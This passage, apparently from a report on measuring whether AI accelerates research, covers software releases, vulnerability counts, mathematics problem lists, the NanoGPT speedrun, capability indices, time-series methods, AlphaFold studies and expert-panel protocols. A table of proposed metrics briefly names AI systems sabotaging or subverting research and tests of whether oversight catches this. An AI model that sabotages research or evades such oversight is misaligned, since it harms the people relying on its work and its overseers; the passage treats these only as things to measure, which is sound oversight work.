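The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. Its estimated value is 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling *X* raises *Y* by about 21%, and no increase in *X* can raise *Y* by more than 26%. After several such stages in a row, a large volume of code can result in only a modest number of releases.

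Even the number of releases may overstate progress. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that the study covers, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. Software that companies write for their own use could also have improved, but the study leaves it out.

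### Discoveries in security, mathematics and optimisation

Counts of discoveries measure progress better than counts of papers. In an August 2026 study, METR collected every public data series it could find in three areas and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain after its checks.

The clearest change is in security vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. The yearly rates below assume the rest of 2026 continues at the same pace.

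| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | 2026 reports that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 18, perhaps 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

These are large increases, but the count depends on how hard people look. METR suggests that the rise could come from heavy spending on the search, including spending on traditional methods by companies that fear AI-assisted attacks. The count would also rise if programmers wrote more faulty code. The additional flaws also vary in importance. On cURL, 12 of the 15 findings that credit AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of newly reported flaws rose by 45% between the second half of 2025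 and the first half of 2026, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10%. Attackers may need months to exploit a new flaw, so that gap could still narrow.

Mathematics has lists of open problems, which let a panel count solutions to questions that experts chose before any AI system could solve them. On the mathematician Ben Green's list of roughly 100 problems, 13 have dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, a little under two a year. After Green revised the list in December 2025, mathematicians and AI systems solved two more problems and half of a third. Two of these three results involved AI, and Green has not yet marked any of the three problems as solved. This is weak evidence of an acceleration, because even if the half counts as a whole, three or more solutions in eight months would happen by chance about one time in eight at the old rate. METR also calls the evidence from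 such lists weak.

The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows a clearer rise, but its dates are unreliable because METR had to infer them from the year of the paper cited for each solution. The list's maintainer also warns against using the site to measure how quickly mathematicians solve problems. Solutions also increased in 2024, and METR has no good explanation. On any list, solvers tend to take the easy problems first, so a new tool may produce a burst of solutions and then a lull without any change in its ability.

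METR found no clear acceleration in seven series on optimisation, where researchers try to make an algorithm faster or more accurate. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, with no sign of a change in that rate. Another series covers matrix multiplication. Mathematicians have proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows no faster than roughly *n* to the power 2.371339, an exponent only 0.0024 lower than in 2010.

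METR finds this puzzling, because one group reported in January that it had advanced the frontier on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, in which case the public series underestimate progress. Or AI may be worse at these problems, or people may have spent less on them. A panel that picked only one of METR's three areas could conclude that AI had transformed discovery or that it had done nothing, depending on the area.

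### Time to a milestone

A panel can measure how long a field takes to get from one milestone to the next, instead of counting results. Famous milestones are too rare for this. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians have solved one. Public competitions produce milestones much more often, and the NanoGPT speedrun is among the best documented. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight specified chips, and the fastest time is the record.

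Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the speedrun set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In an April 2026 note, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers classified every record on two scales with help from the AI coding tool Claude Code. The researcher rated how deep each idea was, from shallow (such as upgrading a library) to breakthrough (a new contribution that others adopt widely), and whether it was imported directly from existing work, adapted from it, or invented for the speedrun.

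Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. These factors multiply, so imports account for more than half of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. Most of the early progress came from catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with about a third of the later ones. That early invention was the Muon optimiser, which developers of much larger models later adopted. A panel that looked only at how fast training time fell could mistake copying for discovery and would miss the shift towards new ideas.

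Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a human. All four are real improvements, but METR rated none of them deep. One agent found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR points out that recent human records look much the same, so its ratings don't show that agents have only shallow ideas. METR also doesn't know how much people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the agents used. The relevant ideas may also have been in the agents' training data.

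By August, METR had counted five contributions from AI and still couldn't tell whether progress had accelerated. The record hardly moved from January to August 2025, then fell regularly from September. Contributors may have used AI without crediting it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports that newer agents do much better on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The best agent, Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps after almost nine days of work, compared with a baseline of 3,290 and a human record of 2,600. That closes 82% of the gap, but an agent that only comes close to an existing record has not yet advanced the field.

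A milestone can also arrive sooner because more people are working towards it, or because it was already close when somebody chose it. The measured pace also depends on which quantity is tracked. METR cites two analyses of progress since GPT-2 was first trained in 2019. One finds that training on fixed hardware has become about 707 times faster, and the other that the cost of training has fallen about 75-fold.

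### Benchmark indices

For AI itself, a panel can consult an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The pace went from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

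Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the finding more thoroughly by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later models. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete half the time) and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

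Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, and Epoch's conclusions held up when it corrected for this. The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has raised a similar concern about Anthropic's own version of the index. The two indices also sometimes differ, and Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's includes more programming and agent tasks.

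An index has no natural unit. Epoch's mathematics measure shows how such scores come about. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*, and a number, *a*, for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%. The distance between two models depends on the formula, and another formula could rank all the models in the same order but space them differently. Suppose three yearly scores are 100, 108 and 123. The yearly gain seems to have nearly doubled, from 8 points to 15. If another scale puts the same models at 100, 110 and 120, there is no acceleration. The essay *General capability* makes this objection and compares the index to IQ, where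 a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase as a step from 115 to 130.

The older scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for the original GPT-4 runs from about 115 to 133, a range equal to more than two years of progress at the earlier rate, so the pace before 2024 is less certain than the pace after it. Even a perfect measure of capability would not isolate the effect of better research, since a developer can also raise a model's score by spending more on computing power.

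### Output per unit of research effort

If a field doubles its output after tripling its staff, it has sped up, but each researcher produces a third less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separate the two effects with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping that growth rate constant now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to less than one-eighteenth of its level then. They also report sharp declines across other products, industries and firms. Conversable Economist's *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020) explains that the whole US economy shows a similar pattern, with many times more researchers but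 only small rises and falls in productivity growth.

The finding suggests that "no change" may be the wrong baseline for a panel. An 18-fold fall over about 45 years is roughly 6% a year. If another field slowed at that rate, the same number of researchers would be working at about 73% of the old pace after five years. If the field instead kept its old pace by using AI, without hiring anyone, its speed-up factor would be nearly 1.4. However, Moore's law may be a poor guide to other fields, and a decline over decades need not continue through any particular five years.

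Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends partly on whether growth is measured as a percentage or an absolute amount. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. A team that adds 10 units a year to a technology achieves 10% growth when the level is 100 and 5% when it is 200. By the equation above, its research productivity has halved, even though it still adds 10 units a year. Neither measure is wrong, but a panel has to know which one its records use.

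Effort is difficult to measure even in a small field. To estimate it for the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked an AI model to judge the work behind each improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up. At that rate, the 33-fold speed-up at the time of the estimate would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into failed ideas, which the records don't show.

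AI also makes it unclear who counts as a researcher. If a laboratory replaces half its researchers with AI agents and produces as much as before, its output per researcher doubles although its research pace has not changed. If it counts the agents as researchers, output per researcher could fall even while the laboratory speeds up.

### Scientists' comparisons of past discoveries

All of these measures leave out importance, which experts can judge directly. For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, Collison and Nielsen (2018) asked scientists which of two Nobel Prize-winning discoveries was more important. In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. A decade's score was the probability that a discovery from it would be judged more important than one from another decade. Choosing between two discoveries is easier than rating each on a scale, and it doesn't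 require judges to agree on what seven out of ten means.

Physicists gave their highest scores to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics emerged. Chemists and medical scientists saw at most a small improvement over the century. Since spending and the number of scientists had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each unit of effort now produces much less progress. The comparison stopped with the 1980s because, at the time of the study, the Nobel committees had honoured little work from later decades.

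Asking judges to compare prizewinning discoveries is a flawed way to measure pace. The number of prizes hardly changes from year to year, so if a field made twice as many equally important discoveries, most of the extra ones would never enter the comparison. Old discoveries have had longer to prove useful and get into textbooks, so judges may prefer them because they are familiar. Recent work could also score higher just because it is in fashion. The long delay between a discovery and its prize is a more basic problem for a panel on AI, which has to judge discoveries only a few years old.

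One way to limit hindsight is to rate problems before anyone solves them. In April 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems, published his choice of the ten most important. One was the unit distance conjecture, which was resolved soon afterwards. His rating could not have depended on who or what would resolve it. Ten problems are too few to measure pace, and METR notes that some overlap or already have an answer. But a panel could collect such ratings for a much longer list.

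### Metrics for the automation of AI research

A panel on AI research could also ask how much of the work AI systems now do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics meant to track how far companies have automated their research, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the process.

| Type | Metrics | What outsiders can observe |
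|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; reductions in the computing power needed for a given performance | Published scores and tests of released models, but not tests of a company's internal oversight |
| Surveys | Staff views on productivity; use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Only what staff agree to report |
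| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Very little without the company's help |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how companies divide computing power between activities; computing as a share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval | Rough estimates of staff numbers and use of computing power |

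The last column partly reflects Chan and colleagues' advice that third parties start with the number of researchers and computing use, which they can estimate from public sources. Outsiders could also design surveys and write software to track researchers' time, but companies would have to let their staff take part. For some of the more sensitive metrics, such as computing as a share of spending, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry totals published.

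The reduction in computing power, which resembles the count of halvings in the 2023 question list, is the most direct measure of research pace. It can be misleading if developers have trained their models for the benchmark, and it too doesn't show how much of the progress came from AI. The number of researchers is easier for outsiders to track but is a less direct measure of pace. Chan and colleagues interpret a falling number as a sign of automation, but a company may also cut staff because it is short of money. A growing share of computing power spent on running models inside the company could mean that agents are doing more of the research, or that they are producing a lot of work that nobody uses.

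## When does a before-and-after comparison support a causal verdict?

Suppose a field records 40, 44, 48 and 53 results in four successive years. An AI system comes out at the start of the fifth year, and the field records 116 results that year. A panel has to decide whether the system at least doubled the field's pace. To do so, it has to estimate how many results the field would have recorded that year without the system, using the four earlier years and whatever else its members know about the field.

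The crudest estimate is that the field would have repeated its previous year's count of 53. That gives a factor of 116/53, or about 2.2, and a verdict of "yes". But the count had risen every year, so a forecast based on the first four years would have been higher than 53.

### Other reasons for a jump

The count had been growing by about 10% a year. If that trend had continued, the field would have recorded 53 × 1.1 = 58.3 results without the system, which makes the factor 1.99. That rounds to 2.0 but just misses the threshold. A straight line through the same four years predicts 57.0 results, which makes the factor 2.04. Four points are too few to tell whether the field was growing by a constant percentage or a constant amount, so the verdict depends on a choice between two predictions that differ by about one result.

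Chance matters more than that choice. If results arrive independently, a field that averages 116 a year will usually record between 95 and 137 in a given year. Dividing those counts by 58.3 gives factors from 1.6 to 2.4. The jump is far too big to be due to chance, but chance could put the measured factor above or below two.

A field may also have received more money or people. Suppose staff rose 30% above trend in the fifth year and output is proportional to staff. The field would then have produced 58.3 × 1.3 = 75.8 results without the AI system, and the factor falls to 1.5. If output grows only with the square root of staff, because newcomers need training and compete for the same instruments, the expected count is 66.5 and the factor is 1.7.

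Whether the panel should make this correction depends on why the people joined the field. If a government programme had already hired them, they would have come without the system, and the panel should subtract their work. If they came because the system had made the field exciting, their work is part of the system's effect, and the factor stays at 1.99. Whoever writes the panel's question can settle this in advance by stating whether such indirect effects count.

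What counts as a result can also change. A journal might start to accept short computer-assisted proofs, or a database might add a new category of entry. If a quarter of the 116 results would not have counted in earlier years, only 87 are comparable with the old ones. Adjusting for both this change and the extra staff lowers the factor to 1.15.

| Assumption added at each step | Results expected without the system | Comparable results with it | Speed-up factor |
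|---|---|---|---|
| The field repeats its previous year | 53 | 116 | 2.19 |
| The 10% growth trend continues | 58.3 | 116 | 1.99 |
| Staff rise 30% above trend and output follows | 75.8 | 116 | 1.53 |
| A quarter of the new results would not have counted before | 75.8 | 87 | 1.15 |

Corrections can also raise the estimate. If staff had fallen 20% below trend, the expected count would be 46.6 and the factor about 2.5. Panel members who look only for reasons to doubt a speed-up will underestimate it on average.

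An unusual year before the release can also distort the comparison. Suppose a strike cut the fourth year's count from 53 to 35, and the 18 missing results came out in the fifth year. The raw ratio is then 116/35, or 3.3. Without the delayed results, the fifth year's count is 98, only 1.7 times the 58.3 expected from the trend before the strike. Even without a backlog, a better year tends to follow a very bad one, so a panel should be wary of any comparison that starts from a low point.

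An AI system may have a preprint, a limited release, a public release and several upgrades, so an analyst can choose among many start dates for the comparison. Someone who looks at the graph first can pick whichever date comes just before the biggest jump. If each of ten possible dates has a 5% chance of preceding an impressive rise by luck, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same arithmetic applies to someone who searches ten fields for a jump. Question writers can prevent both kinds of searching by naming the date and the field before the data come in.

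Gradual adoption makes a real effect harder to find. If 40% of the groups in the field used the system in the fifth year and the others gained nothing from it, a factor of 1.99 for the whole field means that the users worked about 3.5 times as fast. A panel has to know whether the question is about the whole field or only the users. Slow adoption also replaces a sudden jump with a gradual increase, which looks much like the effect of a growing budget. A jump can also come too soon after the system's release to be credibly attributed to it. If a typical result takes 16 months from the first experiment to publication, researchers had begun work on most of the 116 results before the system came out.

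### Interrupted time series regression

Researchers in public health often have to judge a law or a campaign that reached everybody at once. They usually use an interrupted time series. An analyst fits one line to the measurements before the change and another to those after it, then compares the second line with a continuation of the first. In *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015) call this arguably the "next best" approach when randomisation is impossible.

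The standard equation is

Y_t = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X_t + β₃(T − T₀)X_t + ε_t.

Here *Y* is the outcome, *T* is time and *T*₀ is the time of the change. *X* is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and ε is the variation the lines don't explain. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the slope before the change, β₂ is the immediate change in level at *T*₀, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards.

For the invented field, with the years numbered from 1 and *T*₀ = 5, the old line starts at 35.5 and rises by 4.3 results a year. It reaches 57.0 in the fifth year, so the change in level is 116 − 57.0 = 59. One year of data after the release is not enough to estimate the new slope. If the field records 125 and 134 results in the next two years, the new line rises by 9 a year, and the change in slope is 9 − 4.3 = 4.7.

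The count is about 2.04 times the old line in all three years, so a panel member who took the steeper slope as a sign that the system's effect is still growing would be mistaken. A constant speed-up factor changes both coefficients, because doubling a rising line doubles its slope as well as its height. If the analyst uses the logarithm of the count as *Y*, a constant factor changes only the level, and the factor is e^β₂. This assumes that the field would otherwise have kept growing by a constant percentage. The acceleration in Epoch AI's capabilities index is also a change in slope, but the index has no natural unit, so the change can't be converted into a factor.

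Small differences in the equation can mislead experts too. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) is a widely useful tutorial on the method, but its original equation could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected it in a corrigendum. The corrected version, given above, measures time from *T*₀ in the last term. If that term contained *T* alone, β₂ would be the gap between the two lines at year zero, before the series starts, which in the example is about 36 instead of 59.

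According to the tutorial, proposing the shape of the effect before the analysis is essential but often omitted. An analyst might expect a jump, a gradual rise or a rise after a delay. An analyst who chooses the shape afterwards will probably find one that fits. The tutorial also warns about autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring measurements to resemble each other. For example, a large grant may raise a field's output for five years running, and a regression that treats those years as five independent pieces of evidence will understate the uncertainty.

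Panels will also often have too little data to use this method. Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, treat six measurements before the change and six after as the minimum for reliable results. The invented field has four before and one after. Monthly counts would provide more measurements, but twelve months when the same people are working on the same grants contain much less information than twelve separate years.

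Even a long series lets the regression correct only for the earlier trend. Its estimate of the system's effect still includes the effects of everything else that changed in the fifth year, such as the extra staff and the new counting rule.

### Comparison with fields that did not get the system

A comparison series can remove the effect of some of these other changes. Suppose a neighbouring field had no use for the AI system but shared the same funders and journals. Its earlier trend predicted 100 results in the fifth year, and it recorded 120. If whatever caused that 20% increase raised the first field's output by the same proportion, the factor falls from 1.99 to 1.99/1.2, or 1.66.

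This comparison works only if, without the system, both fields would have departed from their trends in the same proportion. Movement of researchers between the fields can also distort the result. If people leave the neighbouring field to work with the new system and its count drops to 90, the same calculation gives 1.99/0.9, or 2.2, but part of that apparent gain is work the neighbouring field lost. If the neighbouring field instead borrows the system's results, its own count rises and the calculation understates the system's influence.

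Fretheim and colleagues tested how much a comparison series matters. They took eight trials that had randomly assigned clinics, hospitals or similar groups to some change in health care. One trial tested two changes, which made nine comparisons. For each, they dropped the control group's data, analysed the rest as an interrupted time series, and compared the result with the randomised trial's. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped in eight of the nine.

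The ninth was a trial in which English family doctors received short educational messages about diabetes. The share of patients who met a blood sugar target had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began, but it also stopped falling among patients whose doctors got no messages. Fretheim and colleagues could not find out why. Without the control group, they would have credited the messages, because the time series, with 24 measurements before the messages began and 35 after, looked like good evidence. A panel may likewise see a trend change exactly when an AI system is introduced and have no way to identify the true cause.

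Agreement in eight out of nine cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because overlapping intervals are an easy standard to meet. In a trial of specialised chest pain units, the conventional analysis put the change in hospital admissions at +1.5 percentage points (from −2.7 to 5.8), while the time series analysis put it at −5.2 (from −9.0 to −1.3). The estimates point in opposite directions, but they count as agreeing because their intervals overlap. The time series may well be the better guide, because before the units opened, admissions had been rising in the treated hospitals and falling slightly in the others, and the conventional analysis ignored those trends. Only four of the eight trials had the minimum of six measurements both before and after the intervention.

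In one of the trials, doctors got electronic alerts about problems missing from their patients' records. They added many of these problems at first and fewer later, probably because a backlog had built up before the alerts began. If an AI system's early successes come from a field's backlog of easy problems, a panel that meets after one year will overestimate the lasting change in pace.

Studies in education and social policy have checked designs that do use a comparison series. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combines 12 of these studies, ten with a randomised trial as the benchmark, and finds a very small average bias, between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. Sims, Anders and Zieger ran four such checks on programmes in schools and estimated the bias at 0.03 standard deviations, measured across schools. In three further checks, *The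 Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* reports no bias where the difference between the groups' earlier trends was clear and easy to model. How well the design agreed with its benchmark depended on those trends and on how the analysts handled them.

These results are a good reason to ask for a comparison series, but they don't fully carry over to a panel on AI. Average bias can be near zero even when individual estimates have large errors that cancel out, and a panel judges only one case. Schools are also easier to match with one another than scientific fields are. Thousands of schools teach the same subjects and give the same tests, but no other field closely resembles combinatorics or structural biology.

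### AlphaFold and structural biology

AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Finding each shape previously took biologists months or years of experiments and often cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 DeepMind released the program's code and free predictions for 365,000 proteins, and a year later the collection covered more than 200 million. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* calls the release one of the most sharply defined AI shocks in any science. Before-and-after evidence should therefore be easier to interpret here than for a chatbot that researchers adopt gradually.

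Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, first counted the protein structures that researchers solved by experiment. The rate barely changed after AlphaFold. The count required several decisions about what to include. Hill and Stein removed near-identical structures that one team had deposited together, which cut the full data set from 234,092 entries to 171,605. They left out the Covid virus. They also dropped the last 12 months, because researchers may keep a deposited structure confidential for up to a year, and including those months would have made the delay in publication look like a fall in output.

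The choice of what to count matters even more. A panel that counted only experimental structures would find no speed-up, while one that also counted predictions would find that the number of available structures had risen more than a thousandfold, from about 130,000 to over 200 million. Neither result is a sensible estimate of how much faster biology went. Predictions can misplace parts of a protein, and they usually show one default shape, though researchers may be more interested in how the protein changes when a drug binds to it.

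Although the count stayed flat, the way researchers work changed. In the most common kind of experiment, they can save effort by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. For over half of the proteins with no similar known structure that were solved with the shortcut, researchers now reported starting from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about a tenth of the others. This is better causal evidence than timing alone because researchers reported which system they used, but it does not show that the field solved more structures.

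Hill and Stein then looked for effects on other biology, using a comparison series from within the field. About 8% of the proteins in SwissProt, a curated database, already had an experimental structure, so the predictions added little for them. The rest got a structure for the first time. Hill and Stein compared growth in the number of papers about the two groups from 2017 to 2024, covering 546,646 proteins and leaving out papers that only reported a structure. If papers about proteins with no earlier structure rose from 100 to 132 while papers about the others rose from 1,000 to 1,100, the relative effect would be 1.32/1.10, or 1.2.

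Growth rates were the right comparison because solved proteins had, on average, 9 to 18 times as many papers before the release, and such unequal groups would not be expected to gain the same number. The two groups had moved roughly in parallel until then. Afterwards, papers about previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that deal with several proteins. The difference had reached 35% to 40% by 2024, so a panel that voted a year after the release would have missed much of it.

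This working paper is careful but has not been peer reviewed, and it doesn't measure a speed-up factor for biology. A relative rise of 20% could mean that AlphaFold increased research on unsolved proteins by 20%. It could also mean that research on them grew by 9% while research on the others shrank by 9%, because biologists switched topics. Hill and Stein describe a shift in the direction of research. If AlphaFold helped with both groups, the comparison understates its effect. Still, an effect of 1.2 to 1.4 on part of a field seems well below a factor of two.

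Hill and Stein also checked whether the papers cite AlphaFold. By 2024 about 2% of all the protein papers did, and the rate was about 50% higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones. They conclude that AlphaFold is probably the main cause of the shift, but the citations support this only weakly. These figures imply that at most 3% of the papers about unsolved proteins cite AlphaFold, whereas a 35% rise means that about 26% of them are extra. Either most researchers who benefit from the predictions don't cite them, which Hill and Stein consider possible, or something else contributed to the rise.

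The size of the estimate also depends heavily on the comparison group. When Hill and Stein counted a protein as solved if a fairly similar one had a structure, the effect fell to between 7% and 17%. In another test, they used only unsolved proteins and compared those that got a prediction with those too short to get one. Research on the first group rose about 14-fold relative to the second, with a range for 2024 from 2 to 200 times. That test uses less than 2% of the data, and Hill and Stein interpret the size of the effect with great caution. Both comparisons suggest that AlphaFold increased research on proteins whose structure it revealed. But a panel that had to place the effect above or below a factor of two would reach opposite answers depending on which comparison it used.

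In early drug research, by contrast, Hill and Stein found no significant shift towards testing whether candidate drugs bind to the previously unsolved proteins, although the data are noisy. The effect on drugs may come later if biologists first have to work out what these proteins do.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) examined 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures, and compared work linked to AlphaFold2 with other leading advances in structural biology and with the field in general. The comparison with other advances is useful because any fashionable new method attracts good researchers and many citations. The benefits for patents and clinical work were moderate and mixed, and Innovation Growth Lab often saw gains from the other advances too. Google DeepMind supported the evaluation, which Innovation Growth Lab describes as independent.

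A study can also find an effect when the outcome it measures hardly changes. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and report that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2. Comparing averages before and after could show no improvement, or even a drop, because it would ignore the further decline the earlier trend predicted. The halt is evidence of an effect only if the decline would have continued without AlphaFold2.

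Researchers disagree about AlphaFold's start date. Hill and Stein use July 2021, when biologists got the predictions. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) uses 2020, when DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold2, and tests whether structural biologists began to work more with computer scientists. It reports no significant effect in 2020, which it attributes to publication delays, and a shrinking effect from 2022 to 2024, which it attributes to easier tools that made computer scientists less necessary. Both explanations are plausible, but delays could explain almost any missing early effect, so a panel should ask how long a delay the researchers had predicted before seeing the results.

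### When the effect is very large

Doctors accept many treatments that nobody has tested in a randomised trial, such as ether for anaesthesia and stitches for large wounds. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) tried to state when this is reasonable. They compare a treatment's effect with what would have happened without it, like a signal against background noise. A sudden change in a stable condition stands out more clearly than a gradual change in a fluctuating one.

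Their simplest example is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds. To avoid dividing by zero, Glasziou and colleagues pretend that half a removal occurred during that time. The ratio of the two rates is then

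1 / (0.5/720) = 1,440.

Suppose a birthmark has not changed for ten years, or 40 periods of three months, and then fades within three months of laser treatment. If we count the zero changes before treatment as 0.5, to avoid dividing by zero, the rate of change after treatment is 1/(0.5/40), or 80, times the rate before. An operation for heartburn cut the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95% to 5%, a ratio of about 20.

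Glasziou and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from such cases. An effect is very likely to be real if the ratio exceeds ten and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance is below 0.01. The threshold of ten comes partly from simulations, in which other differences between patients had to be implausibly strong to produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. They present the rule as a judgement and ask for more evidence. They also warn that one striking success probably exaggerates the effect, because people report successes more often than failures. In a series of 19 children, for example, the mother's breath removed the object from 15.

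A twofold research speed-up fails this test. Glasziou and colleagues cite hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene as cases where non-randomised evidence, with ratios of around two, badly misled doctors. Other changes can easily produce a ratio of this size, as in the invented field, where a 30% rise in staff and a modest change in counting account for nearly all of the apparent doubling.

A tenfold speed-up is harder to attribute to other causes. Suppose the field had recorded 583 results in the fifth year, ten times the 58.3 expected from the trend. The same corrections for staff and counting leave a factor of about 5.8. To explain the whole rise by staff alone, the field would have needed ten times as many people, and a panel would surely notice that. So even without a comparison series, a tenfold rise in the records can justify the verdict that the system at least doubled the pace,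 but not that it multiplied the pace by ten. The rule concerns whether an effect exists, and Glasziou and colleagues accept that other causes may have inflated its size. With the same corrections, the count would have to reach about 3.5 times the trend to support a factor of two, and about 17 times to support a factor of ten.

The rule also assumes a stable background and a quick effect. A bead stays where it is until someone removes it, which takes seconds, but research output can grow by 10% a year or rise with new funding. Some causes of research output can also vary far more than patients do. The almost elevenfold rise in reported OpenSSL flaws satisfies both parts of the rule, but a company can increase its spending on the search tenfold in a few months, so a panel cannot tell from the ratio alone how much of the rise came from AI.

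## How should a panel be chosen, questioned and combined?

The records of the invented field above support speed-up factors from 1.15 to 2.19, depending on which corrections a panel member accepts. An organiser has to turn such different estimates into one verdict without simply favouring whoever argues most forcefully. People who rely on expert judgement in engineering, medicine and ecology have developed several procedures for this, known as elicitation protocols. Four are common:

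- In the Delphi method, members answer a questionnaire without meeting, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again.
- In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), members meet and agree on one probability distribution with the help of a facilitator.
- In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), members estimate privately, discuss, and estimate privately again. The organiser then averages the second estimates.
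- In Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, members also answer test questions whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Members who do well on them get more weight.

### Choosing members and preparing the evidence

A panel assessing an AI system for chemistry needs chemists who can judge which results count. It also needs somebody who knows how the field's funding and staffing changed, and somebody used to estimating what would have happened without the system. One person rarely has all three kinds of expertise, which is one reason to want more than the two or three members of a typical diagnostic panel.

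Members of a SHELF session begin by declaring their interests, their expertise and the evidence they rely on. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes a session about a new test for motor neurone disease. All three experts had helped to develop or study the test, and two had helped to write the grant application for its trial. A panel on an AI system will often have the same problem, because the people who know the system best may have built it, received free access to it or bought shares in the developer. Scientists who compete with its users may have the opposite interest. Excluding everyone with an interest may leave nobody who knows the system. A reasonable compromise is to exclude people with financial ties to the developer and publish everyone else's declarations.

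The wording of the question needs as much care. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing a thought experiment that would produce the answer. For the invented field, it could read: "Suppose nobody had released this system, but all other AI tools had come out on the same dates and funders had kept to their earlier budgets. How many results would the field have recorded in the fifth year?" Members would then know which other tools to assume and how to treat new funding.

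Experts can help word the questions. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, a facilitator went through the questions with the experts, who revised several of them. A panel that resolves a forecasting question can't revise it, because forecasters have already answered the published version. The organiser should therefore test the wording on a few experts before forecasting opens.

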